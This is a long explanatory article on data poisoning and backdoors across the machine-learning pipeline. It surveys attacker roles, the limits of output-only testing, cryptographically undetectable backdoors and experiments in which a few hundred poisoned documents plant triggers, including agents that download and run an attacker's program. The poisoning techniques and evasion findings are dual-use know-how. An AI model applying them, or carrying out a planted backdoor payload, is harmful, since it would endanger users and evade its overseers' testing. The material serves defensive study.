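# Data poisoning and threat analysis across the machine-learning pipeline: what testing a model's outputs can and cannot reveal

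## How a model is trained and served, and where it can be tampered with

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns something an attacker wants. Its most studied form plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. This condition is called the trigger, and it can be a rare string, an ordinary phrase, a topic or a situation. What the model does in response is called the payload. An attacker can also put a backdoor into a system without touching the data, by controlling the training run or by changing the files and settings an operator uses to serve the finished model.

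Developers mostly judge models by their outputs. Output-only testing, also called black-box testing, means choosing inputs, running the model and looking at its answers or actions. White-box inspection means examining the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity while it computes. Output-only testing shows how the model behaves only on the inputs testers try, and an attacker picks a trigger in the hope that nobody will try it. Testers can search for triggers, however, and some are quite common text that they might try anyway.

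### The pipeline, stage by stage

Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or post in a forum can therefore plant documents meant for a future model at the first stage, data collection. Some datasets are even easier to tamper with because they store web addresses instead of content. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide from a software-security non-profit, gives the image dataset LAION-400M as an example. Whoever controls a listed address can change its content after the dataset is compiled. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) explains that attackers can get that control by buying expired domains that a dataset still points to.

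Developers then filter the collected data, removing duplicates, spam and low-quality pages. Data engineers can change this stage, as can the people who write the software they use. A bad change to a filter can let poisoned pages through, or remove clean pages that would have diluted them. Hershkovitz points out that even when nobody has tampered with the filter, normalising and deduplicating text may remove surface oddities that would have revealed the poisoning.

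In pretraining, the training code adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using 260 billion tokens for the largest. Outsiders can tamper with this stage only through the data, but insiders who run the job and anyone who maintains the code it depends on can alter it directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control of source code as a separate attacker capability and mentions random-number generators and third-party libraries as possible targets. There is no natural limit to what a change to the training code could do, because that code produces the weights.

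A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, which takes actions such as running commands. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, use a typical modern order: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. These datasets are small, and people write much of them by hand. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the web.

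Attackers can also tamper with a model less directly, through preference data. Many developers use this data to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks in which a few poisoned comparisons make the reward model give distorted scores when a trigger phrase appears. The main model then learns from those scores. Different attackers can also poison successive stages of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this case and finds that later alignment training deactivates a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning but does not remove it.

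Testing is nominally the next stage, though developers test throughout. They run benchmarks of skill, check that the model refuses harmful requests, and ask people to try to break it. Evaluation staff and suppliers of test sets can alter the tests. Changing a test set can change what people believe about the model without changing the model itself, for instance by removing the one kind of question on which it misbehaves. Testers also tend to have less access than the designers of defences assume. The defences that *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists for finished models need white-box access and a small set of clean data.

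Developers release a model as a bundle of files that includes the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), configuration files and code for running the model. OWASP warns that a change to any file the model needs could introduce a malicious action. Engineers also often compress the weights, storing each number with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and the compressed model differs slightly from the one they tested. Release engineers, conversion services and anyone who re-uploads a model to a sharing site can alter the files at this stage. Even more people can tamper with a model through adapters, which are small files of extra weights that users merge into it to add a new skill. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), people can share malicious adapters and merge them with harmless ones without further training, and the result keeps both the skill and the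 backdoor.

Serving adds text around every message a user sends. A prompt template marks who is speaking, a system prompt gives standing instructions, a retrieval system pastes in documents that seem relevant, and tools add their results. NIST traces many of the security problems at this stage to the model receiving data and instructions through one channel, which lets an attacker slip instructions into what should be data. The operator's staff can edit the template and the system prompt, and anyone who can edit documents in the retrieval store can change what the model receives from it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports work in which a very small number of poisoned entries in the retrieval store produced backdoor behaviour without any training. Strictly, this is not data poisoning, because the training data and the weights are unchanged, but OWASP argues that a retrieval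 store steers the model just as training data does and deserves the same controls.

Some operators also train the model on its conversations with users, which lets any user influence what it learns. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay picked up racist abuse from the people talking to it. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning.

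### From spoiled spam filters to backdoors

The first poisoning attacks date from 2006 to 2010 and targeted security software, including spam filters, detectors of unusual network traffic, and programs that wrote malware signatures. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a popular filter by sending it emails that contained a whole dictionary. The filter learned from these emails as spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and kept legitimate mail out of the inbox. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits and added a single training point, which they had tuned by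 repeatedly moving it in the direction that did the most harm. That point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Both attacks lower a model's accuracy on clean data, so anyone who measures it will see the damage. Nelson's group also tried a narrower attack. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to block that kind of message. When the attacker had good knowledge of the target email, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. Average accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of poisoning because it shifts the model's answers on only one subject.

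*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks. It considers a user who pays somebody else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on a validation set $D$ reaches a threshold $a^*$. The attacker picks a property $P$, with $P(x)=1$ whenever input $x$ carries the trigger, and wants a network that reaches the threshold but gives a different output from an honestly trained network whenever $P(x)=1$. If no example in $D$ carries the trigger, the acceptance test does not constrain the network's output on inputs that do. The paper's backdoored street-sign network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of an honestly trained network.

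But in the worst of the three networks, each built with a different sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who compared each class's accuracy with that of a cleanly trained network would have had reason to ask questions, but buyers who outsource training usually don't have such a network. In the simpler handwritten-digit experiment, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

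A hypothetical bank trains an assistant on posts from customer forums, some of which an attacker has poisoned. The effect depends on the kind of poisoning. If the attacker degrades the model, the assistant confuses fees and dates throughout its answers, and staff notice within a day. If the attacker shifts its answers on one subject, the assistant disparages a rival's mortgages but is reliable about everything else. If the attacker plants a backdoor, the assistant describes the rival's mortgages fairly too, but reveals account details when a message contains a phrase the attacker chose.

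A shifted subject and a backdoor can overlap, because a topic can serve as a trigger. In its discussion of backdoors, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. Detection through testing depends on how likely testers are to meet the trigger condition without looking for it. They may well ask about mortgages, but they will not type the trigger phrase.

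### How researchers measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Language models answer with some randomness, so the rate depends heavily on how many answers the experimenter draws. Hu and colleagues draw 32 per prompt and count a success if any of them contains the payload. By this measure, their largest agent scores 92.7% with a trigger made of ordinary text and 10.5% with a rare string. If a model produced the payload with probability $p$ on each draw, independently and equally on every prompt, the rate over 32 draws would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is already 93% at $p = 0.08$. They chose this measure because an agent in use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair way to estimate danger, but the one-draw rate is the relevant number for a tester who happens on the trigger and draws a single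 answer.

An attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues therefore report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs that contain something similar but not identical to the trigger. When near-trigger accuracy is high, a tester searching for the trigger gets no sign of being close to it.

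Poison rate is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, and it can mislead in two ways. First, the same number of poisoned documents is a lower rate in a larger training set. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 420,000 tokens in all, were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion, though the attacker did the same work in both cases. Second, the rate depends on whether it counts messages or tokens. In the spam-filter study, Nelson and colleagues report that attack emails making up 2% of the messages contained more than six times as many tokens as all the clean mail together.

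### Three attackers

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. Threat analysis is the structured work of deriving threat models for a particular system. For poisoning and backdoors, what the attacker can access matters most.

The *contributor* can only add data. This attacker is worth taking seriously because, as Biggio and colleagues noted in 2012, outsiders can rarely edit an existing training database but can often supply new material to it. In the version that Hu and colleagues test, the contributor places documents in the pretraining corpus without knowing the model's design, the rest of the data or how the developer will deploy the model, and all later training is clean. For example, a supplement maker might pay for four hundred forum posts linking its brand to medical cures without knowing which company will crawl them, or when.

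A contributor who plants a backdoor also needs the trigger to reach the finished model. NIST describes backdoor attacks on predictive models as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both training data and later inputs. An attacker needs less control over later inputs when the trigger is ordinary text, because the victim's own work can contain it.

The *trainer*, the attacker in BadNets, controls the training process. The trainer may add data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand, as long as the delivered model has the agreed design and passes the buyer's checks. For example, a town council might hire a small firm to fine-tune a model for its benefits office. The model could answer the council's acceptance questions well but also approve any application containing a phrase that only the firm knows.

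The *tamperer* changes files or settings after training has finished. For example, a hospital might test an assistant in March, and in April an administrator might edit the system prompt so that the assistant leaves out warnings about one drug. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the change, because they are still the ones the hospital approved, but asking the live system about that drug might.

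One person can play more than one of these roles, and an employee with broad access may play all of them. How much an attacker knows about the system varies separately from which parts they can reach. The term "white-box" can be confusing because NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, while white-box inspection refers to what the defender can see.

### The claim, in three strengths

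People who say that output tests miss training-time threats may mean any of the following.

(a) *Ordinary benchmarks do not reveal a backdoor.* These benchmarks test skill or safety and are not designed with backdoors in mind. Gu and colleagues said such tests did not reveal the backdoor in their digit classifier, and Hu and colleagues say the same of their agents. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

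(b) *A targeted search of outputs does not reveal the backdoor.* The tester suspects a backdoor and searches for it by trying candidate triggers, varying the setting or drawing many answers to the same prompt. Whether the search fails may depend on the trigger, the budget and what the tester knows about the attacker's aims.

(c) *No feasible output test can reveal it in the worst case.* "Feasible" rules out tests that need an impractical number of queries or amount of computation, and "worst case" means the best backdoor that any attacker could build. Cryptographers have defined this claim precisely as undetectability, and it has to be settled by proof. A proof of (c) would not show whether testers can find the backdoors that attackers actually plant, and finding fifty of those would not refute (c).

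## What mathematics proves about finding a hidden trigger by asking questions

### Counting tests

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and each one contains the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that $m$ independent inputs all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To bring that chance down to $\eta$, the tester needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

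tests. If the trigger turns up in one input in a million, 95% confidence of seeing it at least once ($\eta = 0.05$) takes about 3 million tests. An evaluation with 100,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of including it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works through a milder case, a trigger in one input in a thousand, which takes 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. Srivastava states the formula as a minimum, though the proof only shows that this many tests are enough. The true minimum is lower by a fraction of a percent when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the slip makes no practical difference.

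A test can include the trigger and still miss the backdoor. If the payload appears in only 8% of responses to the trigger, the tester needs about 37 million tests instead of 3 million. The tester also has to recognise the payload as wrong, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish and much harder if it recommends a particular supplement. The tests also have to be independent. If a program makes three million prompts by rewording a few thousand originals, they will mostly miss the same triggers.

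The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the test set as much as on the trigger. If a bank's model is triggered by the topic of mortgages, and one in fifty of the bank's test questions is about mortgages, 150 questions are enough. A trigger made of random tokens can be much harder to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester could try every one-token trigger in an afternoon, but there are 2.5 billion two-token triggers and about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token ones. At a million queries a second, trying every five-token trigger would take about 10 billion years. Packing 100,000 tokens of candidates into each prompt might cut that to 100,000 years, if the trigger still worked when surrounded by other tokens.

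So blind guessing won't find a random five-token trigger. But this argument assumes that the tester learns nothing about the trigger from the model's answers to prompts that don't contain it. Practical trigger search relies on those answers revealing something about the trigger.

Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two methods in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain random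 sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to estimate outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To apply these methods to backdoors, the tester must specify the input distribution and the suspect output in advance. Extrapolation would probably also miss a well-made backdoor, because it assumes that rare cases continue the pattern of common ones.

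### Testers who sample and testers who search

Srivastava also works out how wrong a tester's estimate of the deployed model's risk can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and $\delta$ the share of inputs in real use that do. Loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an answer is, and $L$ is the gap in average loss between triggered and untriggered inputs. Now take a safe model and an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on triggered inputs. A passive tester draws $m$ random inputs from the test distribution and looks at the answers. Srivastava proves that, whatever the tester does with those answers, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

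$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The probability that the tester never meets the trigger is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Both models then give the same answers, so the tester has no basis for estimating their risks differently, although their true risks differ by at least $\delta L$. Suppose that $L = 1$ and that the trigger appears in 20% of inputs in use but in only one test input in a million. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.045. A tester who learned nothing and guessed halfway between the two risks would be off by 0.1, so the tests may not have helped much.

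This can happen without an attacker. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very little snow, but whose buyer lives where it snows all the time.

Real testers don't just sample, though. They look at the answers and decide what to try next, and they can use inputs from outside the test distribution. For these adaptive testers Srivastava proves a lower bound of

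$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

The proof uses a random hash function to choose the triggers from all possible inputs, so each input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ and earlier answers don't help the tester predict which other inputs are triggers. The chance that $m$ queries include a trigger is therefore at most $m\varepsilon$, however the tester chooses them.

This bound is much weaker because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the passive one has $\delta$. The scattering that hides triggers from testers also makes them rare in use, so on average only a share $\varepsilon$ of deployed inputs sets off the payload. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a tester who declared the model safe without testing it would misjudge its average risk by at most about one in a million. That error could still matter if the payload were catastrophic, but the theorem doesn't describe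 a model that passes its tests and then misbehaves often in use.

To make triggers common in deployment but hard to find in testing, the attacker needs information the tester lacks. Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. The model splits each input into two parts and misbehaves when one part is the function's output on the other. The attacker can use the secret to complete any input so that it meets this condition. Every deployed input can then be a trigger, while a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one.

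The result holds only if the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava points out, the tester could build a working trigger by picking one part and computing the other. Someone who could read the weights could presumably extract the function, so the theorem applies only to testers who see just the model's outputs. Against those testers, a long random password would hide a backdoor just as well.

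Srivastava's result on white-box inspection is more hopeful. It concerns probes, which look at the model's internals and flag inputs on which the trigger condition seems to be active. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, $\alpha_0$ the share of untriggered inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and $\gamma = \alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$. To estimate the risk in use to within $r$, with failure probability $\eta$, Srivastava calculates that

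$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from real use, and as many from the test distribution, are enough. The rarity of the trigger in testing does not appear in the formula. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and both $r$ and $\eta$ at 0.05, the number is about 62,000 of each.

There are three reasons to discount this result. First, it assumes a random sample of real inputs. A tester who had such a sample and could score the model's answers would need only about 740 inputs to reach the same precision without a probe. Second, the method estimates the loss on triggered inputs from the test samples, and the proof assumes that every sample contributes to that estimate. If triggers are rare in testing, hardly any samples contribute, and the stated number is too small. Third, Srivastava assumes that a good probe already exists, and building one may be most of the work.

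Srivastava is careful to say that all these bounds concern worst-case models, and that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and is satisfied with its accuracy. But the company has kept a key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

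To settle whether the bank could find out, they define undetectability. A detector receives either an honestly trained classifier or a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if no detector that runs in polynomial time can tell which it has with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the detector can only query the classifier, while in the white-box version it also gets a complete description, including the weights.

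The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoored classifier reads part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. It runs the public check alongside the original network and overrides the network's answer if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

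This result holds for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as nearly all of cryptography does. It proves that, in the worst case, no feasible output test can reveal a backdoor planted by an attacker who supplies the finished model.

Even with the weights, the bank couldn't find an input that sets off the backdoor. It could see that something was wrong, however, because, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out, the signature check is easy to find in the weights. Further training isn't a sure remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. (A buyer who fine-tuned a model and found that no weight had moved would probably want to know why.)

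Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues manage it only for networks with a single hidden layer. Their main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random cosine functions and trains only the weights that combine them. The attacker draws the random layer from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but has a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each one and so flips the classification. Telling the tampered layer from an honest one is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies.

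Here the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Verified training, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed program, would therefore not detect the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software, so the attack doesn't need specialist tools. Their statistical tests found no difference from clean models in the weights or the outputs. That result gives only limited support for undetectability, which depends on the hardness proof, because a better test might find a difference.

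Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its owner little that others couldn't get themselves.

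Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers some deep networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored models from clean ones. Again, the backdoor changes only the randomness of the first layer. But the construction requires a random first layer that is never trained, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, but doesn't let the owner dictate an output.

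Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those people use. Their attacker edits the weights of a trained image classifier and adds random noise to hide the edit. On a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three network designs they tried. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original. A buyer who could get the original could compare the files. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and anyone who knew the expected accuracy might notice a drop near 8.5 points.

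The main theoretical result for language models comes from Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Their obfuscation method rewrites programs so that if two programs are the same size and behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart.

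The backdoored model stores a number and checks whether a hidden part of the input produces that number when run through a pseudorandom generator. The attacker makes the stored number by running a secret seed through the same generator. If the number were truly random, almost certainly no input would produce it, so the check would always fail and the model would behave exactly like a clean one. Obfuscation would then make the two models indistinguishable. No feasible test can distinguish the attacker's number from a random one, so no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one either.

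In the language-model version, the released model contains a second, malicious model that takes over when the prompt carries the secret. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the secret can be hidden in normal-looking text, for example as a pattern of deliberate typos. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. Developers don't currently release models obfuscated this way, so an obfuscated model would stand out even if nobody could tell whether it had a backdoor.

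### Giving the defender an input to look at

In all these results the defender has to judge the model without knowing which inputs matter. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender looks at one input as it arrives and decides whether it is the trigger. The defender can also read the model. They set this up as a game:

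1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each half the time, and has to say which.

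The order matters because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing $f$ could make $f$ output 1 only at the trigger and $f^*$ output 1 only at some other random point. Whichever function the defender received, it would have one exceptional point, and the input given with it would be unrelated to that point, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. To win, the defender draws many small batches of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from each batch, and has the new functions vote on the input in question. Most small batches miss the tampered inputs, so the vote usually matches the honest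 function. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender raises the alarm. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the proof shows that this strategy fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

A rarer trigger is harder to find by chance in testing but easier to flag when it appears in an input, because a function that behaves differently on so few inputs is unusual for its class.

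This strategy takes exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues show that a class is defensible if an algorithm can learn it efficiently from examples. Small decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, have an even faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. The defender counts the questions on the input's path through the tree and treats the input as suspicious if there are too many. This works because a change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long branch, which normal inputs rarely reach.

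Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can obfuscate the circuit. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defense is guaranteed to work for neural networks in general. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation used in the proof, but find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense.

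Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The operator runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the results. This removes the backdoor's effect if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change. It also isn't obvious how to apply the defence to text.

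### Which premises hold for a poisoned model

The counting argument applies almost unchanged to every kind of attacker, as long as the tests are independent and the testers have no hint of the trigger. But if a contributor relies on other people to type the trigger, testers who sample from real use can come across it too. A trigger that is common in real use can be rare in testing only if the tests don't resemble real use or the attacker supplies the triggers personally.

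The stronger results also assume that no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one on inputs without the trigger. Poisoning the training data doesn't guarantee this. One of Gu and colleagues' street-sign networks did visibly worse on clean signs, and near-trigger accuracy measures another kind of leak. Even a small leak could make a trigger much easier to find. If a model reacted slightly to each correct token of a five-token trigger, a tester could find the tokens one at a time in at most 250,000 tries, instead of up to $3\times10^{23}$. This is an extreme case, and real leaks may be noisy or absent, but the theorems don't rule it out for poisoned models.

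The attacker's control over the model is probably the premise that matters most. Goldwasser, Kalavasis, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues all assume that the attacker controls the training run, its randomness or the finished weights. This assumption fits a tamperer who can replace the weights after training. It also fits the town council whose contractor fine-tunes its model. If the council looks only at outputs, the contractor could in principle hide a signature check from any feasible test.

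It doesn't fit the contributor, because none of these constructions comes from ordinary training on poisoned text, and nobody in this literature shows that such training could teach a model to verify signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could achieve white-box undetectability, because existing defences look for statistical traces of poisoned examples inside a model. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning influences a model only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces in its internal representations. Both points are about white-box inspection, so they don't show that a tester who sees only outputs would find the poisoning.

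Christiano and colleagues' positive results depend on a random trigger, but real attackers choose their own. Even an attacker who picks a random string doesn't meet the game's requirement, because the trigger must be a typical draw from the inputs people normally send. However, a developer with a poisoned model may have the training data, which the game leaves out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated model. A contributor's trigger has to appear in the poisoned documents for the model to learn it, so a developer who has kept the data can also search there.

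## Experiments that plant backdoors through training data

Unlike the attackers in most of those proofs, a contributor has to rely on ordinary training to turn the added data into a backdoor. To see whether this works, researchers poison a dataset, train a model on it, and test the model on inputs with and without the trigger.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether a bigger training set protects a model by diluting the poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

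Each poisoned document began with genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so a model with a working backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team had the model continue 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (how improbable a text is) of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably damaged.

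One hundred poisoned documents did not plant the backdoor. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training across sizes, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

The team then taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But this backdoor needed many more of them. When the team used fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples, success was high after four batches, or about 4,000 examples. Part of the difference may be that each poisoned example was less effective when a batch contained more of them. In one set-up, 250 examples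 were enough to plant gibberish, but other payloads may need more.

Gibberish is also a low-stakes payload. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

The model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight ordinary benchmarks, so the scores gave no sign of the backdoor. Testing phrases similar to the trigger would have worked better at first, because the newly poisoned model sometimes switched language in response to those too. Further training on clean data soon stopped it from responding to similar phrases, but its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Testers may therefore find fewer hints of a backdoor when the poisoned data appears early in training rather than late.

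### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

Hu and colleagues used a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates through the command line.

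The experiments used two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented transcripts in which an assistant encounters the trigger and issues the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The experiments also used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which people at that company would type during their normal work.

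These are the attack success rates for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three seeds:

| Trigger | Model weights | One sample | Any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
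| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Anyone who happened to give the largest agent a setup task with that company's name in a path would have had an even chance of seeing the payload in the first answer, but a tester who guessed the rare string would usually not have seen it on the first try.

Drawing more answers to the same prompt helps less than the average payload rate suggests. In one run with the rare string, 4.0% of single answers contained the payload. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce it, about 73% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 draws, but only 20% did. Some prompts produce the payload much more often than others, so a tester who can draw only a fixed number of answers should vary the prompts.

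Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. The rate was 0.0% on 300 ordinary command-line tasks. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the worst model issued it in 0.06% of samples, or about one in 1,700. At that rate, a tester who didn't know the trigger would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once in about 5,000 independent samples. Other models issued it less often or not at all.

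The ordinary-text trigger was tested with fewer controls. Hu and colleagues did not give those models setup requests containing another company's path, so nobody knows how they respond to text that closely resembles the trigger. That matters because requests to download or install something might elicit such a command without any trigger, which is why the team excluded them from the rare-string tests.

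Capability tests showed nothing suspicious. The poisoned agents with 4 billion weights matched the clean model on general benchmarks. They got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

Testing the model before post-training would have been a poor guide too. At that stage the ordinary-text trigger produced the payload on an average of 30% of prompts in 32 samples, ranging from 1% to 85% across the three seeds. Clean supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92%, and the later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't learned the conversation format in which the trigger will appear, so clean fine-tuning can bring out a backdoor that was already there.

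Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% in 32 samples with the ordinary-text trigger at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but don't correct a false belief. The backdoor also worked on file paths that weren't in any of the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

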